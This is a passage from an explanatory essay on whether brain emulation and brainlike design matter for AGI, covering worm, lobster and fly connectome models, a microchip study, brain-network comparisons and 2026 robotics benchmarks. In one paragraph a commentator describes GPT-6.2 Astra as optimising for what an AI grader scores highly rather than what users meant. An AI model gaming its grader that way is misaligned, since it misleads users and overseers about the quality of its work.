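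The Human Brain Project's goal was so far out of reach from the start because the project was oversold. Christoph Ebell, who became its executive director, described a "feedback loop" in which people asked for more exciting proposals, scientists promised more, and everyone repeated the promises. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist who wasn't involved, doubts that the project would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

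The missed dates are little evidence against emulation, because there was never good reason to expect an emulated human brain by 2019 or 2023. Many neuroscientists said at the time that those dates would be missed, and they were right. That is a reason to be skeptical of new dates from people raising money for emulation. Schons's dates for a mouse and a human deserve some of that skepticism too, although he publishes his costs and assumptions, so others can check them.

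## Whether a wiring diagram is enough to reproduce a brain

Blue Brain had to guess how its neurons were wired. Researchers have had the actual wiring diagram, or connectome, of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986, and nobody has convincingly emulated the worm either. Critics take this as a sign that a connectome leaves out too much. It usually doesn't show how strong a synapse is or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and it misses chemical signals that travel outside the synapses. It also records the wiring at only one moment, so it doesn't show how connections change as the animal learns. If these omissions matter, cheaper scanning won't be enough to produce an emulation.

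### Forty years with a map of the worm

*C. elegans* is about a millimeter long and has 302 neurons. White, Southgate and colleagues worked out its wiring in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986). According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), this was the first complete set of synaptic connections for any animal.

Two projects set out to simulate the worm in the early 2010s. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* describes OpenWorm, a decentralized group of academics who wanted a complete open-source model, and Nemaload, which David Dalrymple ran at MIT. The LessWrong post *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* quotes him as giving a 76% chance of a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system by June 2014, and a 99.8% chance by January 2020. Both dates passed without one. In 2015, OpenWorm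 co-founder Stephen Larson said the project was only 20 to 30 percent of the way there.

BAAIWorm, a newer model from a Chinese group, has made some progress by connecting detailed neurons to a simulated body that crawls. But *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) points out that the model covers one kind of behavior and isn't a digital twin of the whole nervous system. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes the behavior of both worm models as limited and often inaccurate. In its February roadmap, OpenWorm (2026) lists most of its work as still to be done.

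In McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, an MIT graduate student who wants to build a digital brain, concludes that a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He may be right, but 40 years of failure is weaker evidence for this than it sounds, because nobody seriously tried for the first 25 and, as Schons notes, the groups who did try had little money. Checking the wiring diagram against signals in a living worm is more informative.

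### Measured signals against the map

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording how the other neurons responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. To predict the responses from the wiring, they simulated the same experiment using synapse counts from the connectome, estimates from gene activity of which connections were inhibitory, and standard assumptions about timing. The simulation included signals that reach a neuron indirectly, through several others.

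Directly connected neurons were more likely to respond to each other, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But across all pairs, the predicted sizes were less accurate than guessing the average response every time. Many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response, while some pairs responded strongly even though the model predicted almost no response.

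Randi and colleagues looked for the cause in two ways. They let the strength and sign of every wired connection take whatever value best fitted the measurements, without adding any new connections. This helped, but the match was still poor. (Signs are hard to infer because a neuron can send mixed messages. One called AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbor AIY with glutamate, but it also sends AIY a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signal, and the overall effect is to excite it.)

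They then repeated the experiment in mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and similar chemicals, which can drift to cells that have no synapse with the sender. Signals in the mutants matched the wiring somewhat better. The comparison also revealed 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through drifting chemicals, sometimes in less than a second. This fits earlier work. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) used gene activity to map the worm's likely chemical links and found a second set of networks mostly outside the synaptic one.

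Some of the mismatch may come from the experiment or the model rather than the connectome. The worms carried so many added genes that, even when free to move, they crawled at about a fifth of the usual speed or less, and the researchers held them still for the recordings. The model's assumptions about timing could also be wrong, but that wouldn't explain why neurons with no direct connection stop responding when a mutation blocks the drifting chemicals. It's less clear how much these chemicals matter in bigger brains, where they have further to drift.

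For emulation, the most useful result is that the measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the connectome did. The connectome therefore lacks information needed to predict activity, but people can measure that information, at least in a worm. Models that use such data are also improving. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes one that reproduces activity in the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. These results are evidence against copying a brain from its wiring alone, but much weaker evidence against copying it from its wiring and a lot of other data.

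### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The worm results don't show how precisely a modeler would need to know the missing values. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this question in a small circuit that controls part of a lobster's stomach. Three kinds of neuron in the circuit fire bursts in a fixed, repeating order, so it is easy to tell whether a model works.

Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse could have one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to take over the receiving cell. Each neuron came in five or six versions with different ion channels. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations, and about four million (20%) fired in the right order. They then compared 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. Of all the simulated circuits, 452,516 (2.2%) were within the normal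 range on all 15 features.

The successful circuits had little else in common. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength in the range tested, and every combination of the three neurons worked with some set of synapses. Circuits with identical synapses could also produce very different rhythms if their neurons differed.

This has mixed implications for copying a brain. Apart from the synapses set to zero, all 20 million circuits have the same wiring diagram, yet about 98% of them don't produce a normal rhythm, so the diagram doesn't determine what the circuit does. But a copy doesn't need one exact set of values, because hundreds of thousands of sets produce a normal rhythm.

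Two circuits that fit the same recordings may behave differently when the temperature or hormone levels change. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 working models of the same circuit and altered their values at random. The models differed in how much change they could tolerate, but all were more sensitive to changes in the neurons' own ion channels than to changes in the synapses. This may be partly because the models had 27 channel settings and only seven synapses. The finding is a problem for emulation because electron microscopes show synapses well and ion channels hardly at all.

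Prinz and colleagues concluded that real lobsters might vary as much as the working models do. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues criticized this conclusion in *Models wagging the dog*, drawing on their own experiments and models. Their worry is reasonable, since a setting can work in a simulation without any animal using it. But modelers would have the same problem even if all lobsters were nearly identical, because recordings of normal activity would still fit hundreds of thousands of settings.

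### A connectome that does work

A wiring diagram was enough to reproduce one complicated device, the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies this chip. Hobbyists and engineers had photographed a nearly identical chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation built from this diagram runs old video games correctly.

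Jonas and Kording treated the chip as an animal and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviors. They wanted to know whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal how the chip works, which engineers already know.

- They removed transistors one at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only some games. It would be tempting to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", but in fact each does some tiny general job, such as part of an addition.
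- They checked whether a transistor's activity tracked the brightness of the latest point on the screen. For a few it did so strongly, although none of the examples they showed was directly involved in setting the brightness.
- They averaged activity over regions of the chip, as brain scanners do, and found rhythms much like those in real brains. The rhythms were by-products of the computation.
- They looked for a few underlying signals in the activity of all the transistors at once. This did pick out the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, but not how the chip processes information.

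None of this came close to the explanation in an engineering textbook, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to a unit that does arithmetic. The study is a good argument against expecting data alone to explain a brain. But it is mildly encouraging for emulation, even though people often quote it as an argument against mapping brains. The copy of the chip ran perfectly, and its makers didn't need any of the methods that failed.

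However, like the programmers of video-game emulators, they already knew how the parts worked. The chip has only one type of transistor, and it doesn't change with use. This shows that a wiring diagram can be enough when the parts are simple and well understood. The experiments on worms and lobsters suggest that neurons aren't yet understood well enough.

### How much the fly's wiring can do

The best evidence for the view that a wiring diagram is enough comes from the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a crude model of 127,400 neurons from a fly's brain. Every neuron was an identical integrate-and-fire unit that stayed silent until something excited it. The strength of each connection depended on its number of synapses, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory was based on software that predicts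 transmitters from microscope images. The model wasn't trained, and its one free parameter was the size of a single synapse's effect.

When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron called MN9, which helps a fly extend its mouthparts to eat, fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only one of 100 simulations.

Some of the model's predictions weren't obvious from counting synapses. For example, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae both connect to a neuron involved in grooming, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and experiments in live flies confirmed this. The second group seems to excite inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

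#### Where the 91 percent comes from

Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, and 91% were right. The predictions were about two circuits, one for feeding and one for grooming the antennae. A typical prediction was that a certain neuron responds to sugar, or that activating it makes the fly extend its mouthparts.

Even for those circuits, the 91% figure makes the model look better than it is. One experiment tested most of the 164 predictions. The team activated 106 types of neuron in live flies to see which ones made the mouthparts extend, and the model was right about 101 of them. But only 14 types had any effect, so answering "no effect" every time would have given the right answer for 92. The model did better than that, finding 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm. On the remaining predictions, its accuracy was 84%, which is still good for a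 model with one free parameter.

Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) has since given the 91% figure a different meaning. It reports that 139,255 simulated neurons make a virtual fly walk and groom at "91% behavior accuracy", and credits the figure to Eon Systems, a San Francisco company. Eon's own account of its fly gives no accuracy figure. Nobody has shown that a simulated fly behaves 91% like a real one, and it isn't clear what that would mean.

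#### The fly with a body

Eon, where Shiu now works, released a video of the virtual fly in March 2026. The fly follows taste cues toward food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, and then eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross's claim that this was a complete brain emulation in a virtual body.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The team joined Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body, and the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A few of the brain model's output neurons set things like speed and direction, while separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The team chose by hand how much each neuron affects the body. The virtual fly also has a visual system, but Eon calls its activity "decorative"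 because it hardly affects what the fly does. Learning, hunger and other internal states are largely missing. Eon warns against treating the virtual fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

The video therefore adds little evidence about wiring beyond the 2024 paper, and Eon's account doesn't mention trying the same body with scrambled wiring. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) did try this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They used a newer map that includes the nerve cord, which is roughly a fly's spinal cord, so signals could reach the neurons that control the legs. Their model had 172,433 neurons and kept the parameters from Shiu's model. Fixed rules turned odors into activity in the smell neurons, and activity in the leg neurons into steps.

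Twenty simulated flies went through nine arenas with 32 sources of odor hidden behind walls, and reached 95% of the sources. They reached 18% when each neuron kept its number of connections but its partners were scrambled. When a successful fly's leg commands were replayed with its senses switched off, it reached only 2%, so the fly had been responding to its surroundings.

This is impressive for a network that nobody trained, but the same paper has a useful list of failures. The team also tested 15 pathways whose function in real flies is known, and only seven worked as they should. Some of the failures were due to things the map leaves out:

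- A large neuron that triggers escape jumps couldn't activate the motor neuron for the jump. In a real fly the two have an electrical connection, but the map has only 13 chemical synapses between them. The pathway worked once the team added the electrical part by hand.
- Any odor set off 68% of the Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells. In real flies it's 5 to 10%. The team had to cut one class of synapse to 15% of its predicted strength to get a realistic response.
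- The software had also labeled a neuron that damps the Kenyon cells in real flies as one that excites them.

The simulated flies showed a limited form of learning. When the team added a rule under which dopamine weakens the synapses that active Kenyon cells make, the flies began to avoid an odor they had previously approached. The rule came from experiments on real flies, not from the map. This matters for AGI because a copied brain that can't learn can't take on new work. The result also suggests that if a few general rules cover most learning, modelers can make up for the missing plasticity by adding those rules to the wiring.

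*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with comparisons like 95% against 18%. Modelers often choose the unknown values so that the real wiring works, then use the same values for scrambled wiring, which puts the scrambled wiring at a disadvantage. Liu tested this on a model of how flies learn smells. With the real wiring from the Kenyon cells, the model scored 9 percentage points higher on odor memory than with a shuffled version, even when each had its own best settings. But when Liu allowed only settings that agreed with measurements from real flies, the real wiring scored 9 points lower. With the mix of active Kenyon cells that brain imaging suggests, the model with the real wiring couldn't learn at all. Real flies can, so something in the model must be wrong.

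Other results held up in Liu's tests, including the role of wiring in a fly's sense of direction. Minnick and colleagues gave both kinds of wiring the values from Shiu's model. Shiu's group had picked those values for a real connectome, so some of the gap Minnick's group found may come from this bias, though it seems unlikely that all of it does.

#### The male fly

In September 2026 researchers at Google, the Janelia research campus in Virginia and elsewhere published a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, making it the largest brain map so far by number of neurons (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Maps of female flies already existed, so researchers can now see where the sexes differ. For instance, one type of neuron has two extra branches in males. Researchers can also start to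 measure how much wiring varies between individual flies in the parts where the sexes are alike.

The new map gives modelers a second complete route from the senses to the muscles. It is still static, so it doesn't show plasticity or supply the other values that modelers have to guess. Januszewski and Jain also describe how researchers modeled learning in the elephantnose fish by combining a connectome of part of its hindbrain with other information. This work is probably a better guide to what emulation needs than a larger map would be.

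### Reading a memory from a scan

All the fly models so far represent a typical fly. If one of them finds food, that may be because evolution built the behavior into the wiring that all flies share. An emulation should also do what one particular animal learned to do, and this would be a much better test of whether a scan contains enough. In flies it could go like this:

1. Take 20 flies that are as genetically alike as possible. Give half of them an electric shock whenever they smell odor A, and the other half a shock whenever they smell odor B. Check that each fly has learned to avoid the right odor.
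2. Preserve and scan the brains, without telling the modelers which fly had which training.
3. Build a model of each fly from its scan and expose it to both odors.
4. Record which odor each model avoids, and compare this with what the real fly did.

A model of an average fly would do no better than chance, since it contains no information about the individual fly. Guessing would get at least 15 out of 20 right only about 2% of the time. The modelers would have to fix their methods in advance and make their predictions by running the models. Otherwise they could train a program to spot which synapses look different after a shock, which might give the right answers without emulating anything.

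The test would be expensive, but not absurdly so. If mapping costs about $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 5,000 Kenyon cells in each of 20 flies would cost about $10 million. The modelers would also need some of the surrounding neurons. The bigger obstacle is that almost nobody collects data on both structure and function from the same animal. Zanichelli and colleagues describe such datasets as exceptionally rare.

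Success would show that a scan can capture at least a simple memory, and that modelers know enough to reproduce it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because learning might change how much transmitter a synapse releases without changing how the synapse looks under an electron microscope. If the models failed, the modelers should repeat the test with scans that also label the relevant molecules. If the models still couldn't tell which odor had come with the shock, the critics would have a much stronger case than they now have from the worm.

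## How much likeness to the brain matters

Brain emulation researchers are trying to recover ion channels and drifting chemicals, while the networks behind chatbots have nothing like either. Critics have drawn nearly opposite lessons from this difference. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that resemblance to the brain is no reason to expect intelligence. In 1988 Dreyfus and Dreyfus had suggested that a network may need to be far more like us, with a similar brain, body, needs and culture, before it can generalize (give appropriate outputs for inputs that were not in the training data) as people do. Both arguments predate the capable networks that people can now examine.

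### The flapping-wing argument

In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected to people who expected a network to think because it was highly parallel, like a brain. He compared this to the magical belief that pouring water on the ground will bring rain. Artificial neurons, he wrote, resemble real ones "the way that a ball bearing resembles a foot", and even earthworms, which have real neurons, aren't intelligent. His main point was that two things that share one property need not share another. A computer chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the circuit would do it, not because its solder beads look like abacus beads.

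Yudkowsky made the same point about flight. People built machines with flapping wings because birds flap, and the machines didn't fly. The Wright brothers looked at birds, but they predicted that their airplane would fly by calculating lift, and that calculation would have been just as valid if birds had never existed.

His test for any design for an intelligent machine was whether its designer could explain, without mentioning the brain, why it would be intelligent. A designer would fail by arguing that a computer will think because it performs as many operations per second as the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom made similar counts, but the objection does not apply to them because they assumed that the computer would be running a copy of a brain.

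Several commenters replied that analogy is a good source of guesses, as long as people check them some other way. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was dismissing some comparisons as superficial when they rested on deeper causes. Another commenter argued that if X has a hundred properties and Y shares the first, then "Y has all hundred" should be more probable than any particular mix of shared and missing properties, because it is simpler. But he conceded that the mixes are more probable in total, because there are about 6 × 10²⁹ of them.

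Hanson and the others were right that analogy can be evidence. Everything known to be intelligent in 2008 had a network of neurons, so it was sensible to try a network. But this was only a guess, because earthworms also have networks of neurons and are not intelligent.

Commenters also argued that the objection doesn't apply to a precise enough simulation, since an accurately simulated bird will fly in accurately simulated air. Yudkowsky had allowed for this by exempting a network as similar to human brains as human brains are to one another. One participant still doubted that anyone had ever reproduced a useful biological function by modeling the cells accurately, without understanding how the circuit worked. Shiu's fly model now comes close to an example, since nobody programmed in what feeding requires.

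### Whether Yudkowsky predicted that networks would fail

In 2023, when language models clearly worked, people on LessWrong argued about what Yudkowsky had meant. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, collected passages from 2008 to show that Yudkowsky had dismissed neural networks themselves, not just a bad argument for them. In one, Yudkowsky called himself "no fan of neurons". In another, he described someone who builds a big, complicated network and expects intelligence to emerge, then wrote, "And nothing happens."

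Yudkowsky's defenders answered that a person can expect neural networks to work and still think that most people who expect this have poor reasons. They added that the networks of 2008 did need more than a likeness to the brain, such as better architectures and a training task that requires broad knowledge. GPT-4's network would not have learned to write essays if it had been trained only on chess. Some suggested that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about the promise of networks because he thought they would be hard to make safe. Turner replied that Yudkowsky could have said nothing, or published a coded prediction to reveal later.

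Turner has the better case about the forecast. The passages are hard to reconcile with an expectation that networks would succeed, and Yudkowsky's later surprise at GPT-4 also suggests he didn't expect them to. But the failed forecast doesn't refute the argument, because nobody has shown that networks succeeded by resembling the brain.

Yudkowsky's real mistake was to think that builders would need a theory of intelligence first. One critic brought up the Montgolfier brothers, who flew a hot-air balloon in 1783 while believing that smoke was what lifted it. They could build a balloon, watch it and build a better one, so a wrong theory didn't stop them. Backpropagation and falling error rates gave AI researchers a similar way to improve networks that they couldn't explain. (Yudkowsky also thought it unwise to build minds that nobody understands, which is a separate objection.)

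### What a neuron does that a unit does not

The ball-bearing remark raises a question that people can study, which is how far apart the two kinds of neuron really are.

Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA and later studied the brain, criticized the new networks in the journal *Nature* in 1989. Backpropagation sends error information from each connection back to the unit that sent the signal. In a brain, this would seem to require fast signals running backward along the axon, from the synapse to the cell body, which Crick thought very unlikely. He also objected that a single unit could excite some of its neighbors and inhibit others, which neurons in the cortex don't normally do.

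A brain might use separate fibers to carry the errors back, but then something would have to keep every return synapse matched to its forward partner. In the earlier worked example of backpropagation, the error went back to hidden units A and B through the same weights, 2 and −1, that had carried their signals forward.

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through random weights that never changed, and their networks still learned, so the match isn't always necessary. If the return weights in the example were 1 and 0.5, A would get half the proper correction and B would at first get a correction in the wrong direction. But as training goes on, the forward weights shift until the random feedback is roughly right. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested this and related methods, which did well on handwritten digits but far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a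 harder problem. Crick's objection is therefore weaker than it was, but nobody has shown that the brain uses anything equivalent to backpropagation.

Timing is another large difference. The leaky neuron described earlier is sensitive to how close together its inputs arrive. A unit in a transformer lacks this sensitivity because it produces one number each time the network runs. The network instead tracks order by labeling positions in the text. Neurons also form loops, so activity can circulate for as long as it's useful. In a standard transformer, signals go straight through the layers, and the network can return to an earlier result mainly by generating text and then processing that text as input.

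The third difference is how much one cell can do. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured this in 2021 by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of a single neuron from a rat's cortex. The model neuron received signals at 1,278 synapses. Each network received the same incoming spikes and had to predict, to the millisecond, when the model neuron would fire. Networks needed five to eight layers to do this well, and one successful version had seven layers of 128 units. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Most of the complexity came from that receptor, which makes inputs to the same branch of a dendrite reinforce each other.

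In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported that dendrites in slices of human cortex respond strongly to a moderate input and weakly to a stronger one. In their model, this let one neuron compute exclusive-or, which a single artificial unit can't do.

Counting one unit as one neuron therefore underestimates the brain's complexity, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. But the imitation study doesn't show that a thinking machine needs all this complexity. The network had to reproduce the timing of one particular cell's spikes, and a machine that does the brain's work in some other way doesn't have to. For example, a designer who wants exclusive-or can add a hidden unit.

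### Whether training makes networks resemble brains

Networks with unbrainlike parts might still arrive at brainlike ways of representing pictures and sentences. Researchers usually test this as follows:

1. Record brain activity while someone looks at pictures or reads sentences.
2. Give the network the same pictures or sentences and record the activity of its units.
3. Find the weighted sum of the units' activity that best matches each part of the brain recording.
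4. Use those weights to predict the brain's response to items left out of step 3, and score the predictions.

In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that neural networks that were better at recognizing objects also better predicted the activity of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex, although nobody had trained the networks on brain data. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models and found that those better at predicting the next word usually matched the brain better too. In one set of brain scans, the best models predicted almost all of the variation that wasn't noise. Even some models with random, untrained weights did surprisingly well.

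The untrained models' success should have been a warning, since they knew nothing about language. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues found simple explanations for much of the match between models and brains. Brain scans drift slowly, so recordings made close together in time look alike whatever the person is reading. Many studies had picked their test sentences at random, so most test sentences had neighbors from the same passage in the fitting data. A predictor that contained only information about which sentences were close together beat the language models. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentence length and position explained the untrained models' success. Those two things plus the meanings of individual words explained most of the trained models' success.

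Another difficulty in step 3 is that a network that works quite differently from the brain can still match brain scans well, because it provides so many numbers to combine. One layer of the largest GPT-2 model gives 1,600 numbers for each word, while the scans that the best models predicted so well covered only 627 sentences.

Better-controlled studies still find some convergence between neural networks and the brain. In 2025 Joséphine Raugel and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained many versions of one vision model that differed only in size, amount of training and type of picture, which earlier comparisons had not separated. Larger models, longer training and the use of everyday photographs rather than satellite or microscope images each brought the network closer to human brain activity.

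But a network's match with the brain doesn't keep rising with its ability. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that vision networks had become worse at predicting neurons in the monkey's visual cortex as they became more accurate on ImageNet. In 2014, the more accurate networks had predicted them better. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tracked language models through training and found that the match with the brain's language areas leveled off early, at about the time the models mastered grammar, while the models' knowledge and reasoning kept improving.

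The likeness therefore looks like a by-product of learning similar tasks from similar material. This supports Yudkowsky's argument in one way, since networks' later gains don't seem to come from becoming more like brains. It also counts against the idea that a machine must be a near-copy of the brain to be capable.

### What counts as the same type

The Dreyfus brothers raised a problem that would arise even for a network with perfect neurons. A trained network should treat new inputs "of the same type" the way it treated its training examples, but nothing in those examples determines the type. If the network does something unexpected, one can call this a failure to generalize or say the network was using a different definition of the type all along.

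The number sequences in intelligence tests always have more than one possible answer. Most people continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, because each number is twice the one before. But the same five numbers also come from putting one to five points on a circle, joining every pair with a straight line, and counting the regions inside, if no three lines cross at one point. With six points, the count is 31.

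Any other answer is possible too. This formula gives the first five terms correctly whatever number c is:

2ⁿ⁻¹ + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)/120

For n from 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the second part is zero too. For n = 6, the second part equals c, and the formula gives 32 + c. Anyone who wants the next number to be 100 can set c to 68. Giving more terms of the sequence doesn't fix the next number, because someone can always add another bracket. People say 32 because they share a sense of which rules are simple and reasonable.

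A designer can get the same answer by limiting which rules the network is able to learn. If the only rules allowed are "multiply by a fixed number", the first two terms determine the rest. The Dreyfuses objected that the intelligence then comes from the designer. The network will do well in the context the designer had in mind but lack the common sense to adapt to others. They concluded that a network might need the size, architecture and initial connections of a human brain to share our sense of what is reasonable. To learn this from its own experience, it would also need our desires and emotions, and a body that moves and gets hurt as ours does.

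The problem later showed up clearly in vision networks. In a 2019 study, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while a standard network trained on ImageNet chose it 22% of the time. The network would usually call the cat an elephant. Elephants in its training pictures had both the shape and the skin, so the pictures did not show which one made something an elephant.

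However, the same kind of network, still without a body, went by shape 81% of the time when the researchers trained it on pictures with scrambled textures. By scrambling the textures, they had supplied their own sense of what matters, as the Dreyfuses would expect. But in 2023 Google researchers reported 87% for a network with 22 billion weights trained on billions of ordinary pictures. Its larger size and more varied examples had moved it most of the way toward the human definition.

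### What networks pick up from human text

Language models are a much harder case for the Dreyfus argument. They have no body, nothing hurts them, and their architecture is unlike the brain's. But people wrote most of the text they learn from, and nearly every sentence reflects the writer's sense of what is relevant and reasonable. If a network continued 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 100, it would be wrong on most pages where the sequence appears, and training would correct it. Later in training, people choose between the model's answers, which adds more human judgment.

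The Dreyfuses considered two ways for a network to acquire our sense of what is appropriate. A designer could build it in, or the network could live a humanlike life. They didn't consider that a network might learn it from an enormous record of other people's lives. They did say that intelligence depends on goals picked up from a culture, and text carries a good deal of culture.

ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games, is close to the Dreyfuses' example because players have to guess rules that the designers found natural. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with software adapted to OpenAI's models, and 62.7% with the standard software. It also needed about half as many actions per level as people did. The organizers point out that these closed games lack the open-endedness of the real world, which is where the Dreyfuses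 expected AI to have trouble. Still, a system with no human sense of what makes a rule reasonable could hardly have scored so well.

The argument is stronger where nobody can check what is appropriate. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what the person meant. This is one commentator's judgment, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is also negative. His account fits the Dreyfus view fairly well. A proof is right or wrong whatever anyone wants, so a network can get better at proofs without sharing our needs. Training on such problems may therefore teach it little about what people want from an ordinary request.

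### Robots

If human understanding depends on having a body, robots should be where language models struggle most, and in 2026 they often did.

In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis released AA-Robotics-Sim, a test of how well language models can control a robot. Nine models each controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints by writing code, while a separate program kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and was then tested in rooms it had not seen. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. Results differed sharply between tasks, as Laurente-Ticong describes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. All nine models steered perfectly through a warehouse, and Astra got full marks for playing a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes.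 The robots that managed to move a box pressed it between their palms, and none did it by closing their fingers around the box. In a separate experiment the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once.

Other tests show the same pattern. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Astra excelled at tasks that needed knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number, but was poor at precise movements, such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialized robot models were more precise but couldn't cope when the meaning of the task varied.

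Some of the failures have little to do with understanding. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts. Better control software, with no change to the model, raised this to ten out of ten and cut the median time from 16.6 minutes to 4. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* notes that Astra also stops for seconds at a time to think about its next movement, which would make it too slow to catch a falling cup.

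Robots handle objects much better when their models are trained on movement. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on November 10. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz factories, one in Hungary and one in Germany, a humanoid robot took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them on trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). In the laboratory, the company tested the model on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette.

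That is one narrow job, and one failure in 25 is a lot on a production line. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the last 4% to be difficult. His colleague Carolina Parada said that developers must choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many things.

The body doesn't have to be very human, either. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs both a humanoid with five-fingered hands and a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that DeepMind trained the model on 5,000 hours of touch data, so that one robot can use what another has learned. Touch may not be essential for some jobs that seem to need it. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence inserted a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. In Scientific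 American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who had designed a set of hard challenges says he had expected both tasks to require a sense of force.

These results count against the claim that a network needs a humanlike body before it can understand the everyday world. Language models learned what people use rags for long before they could pick one up. In 2022, Google's SayCan system was already using such knowledge to plan a robot's chores. An AGI needn't be able to load a dishwasher, because that isn't intellectual work.

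But the Dreyfuses were right to see common sense about physical things as a skill, which they described as knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases, and to doubt that anyone could write it down as facts and rules. The models that broke the dish had the information that it was fragile but lacked the skill to handle it. Physical Intelligence's robots learned their skills from people who guided them by remote control through the same task hundreds of times.

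## Whether neural networks can represent structured thought

In 1988, when neural networks were becoming popular again, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which raised an objection that people still argue about. They pointed out that anyone who can think one thought can also think its rearrangements, a property they called systematicity. They argued that networks either fail to explain this property or explain it only by imitating a symbol system. Their objection was more basic than the Dreyfus brothers' earlier doubt that a network could share our sense of what is reasonable, because Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that a network's thoughts have parts.

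### The argument from systematicity

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, present the argument with the sentence "Ann introduced Bill to Claire". It goes roughly like this:
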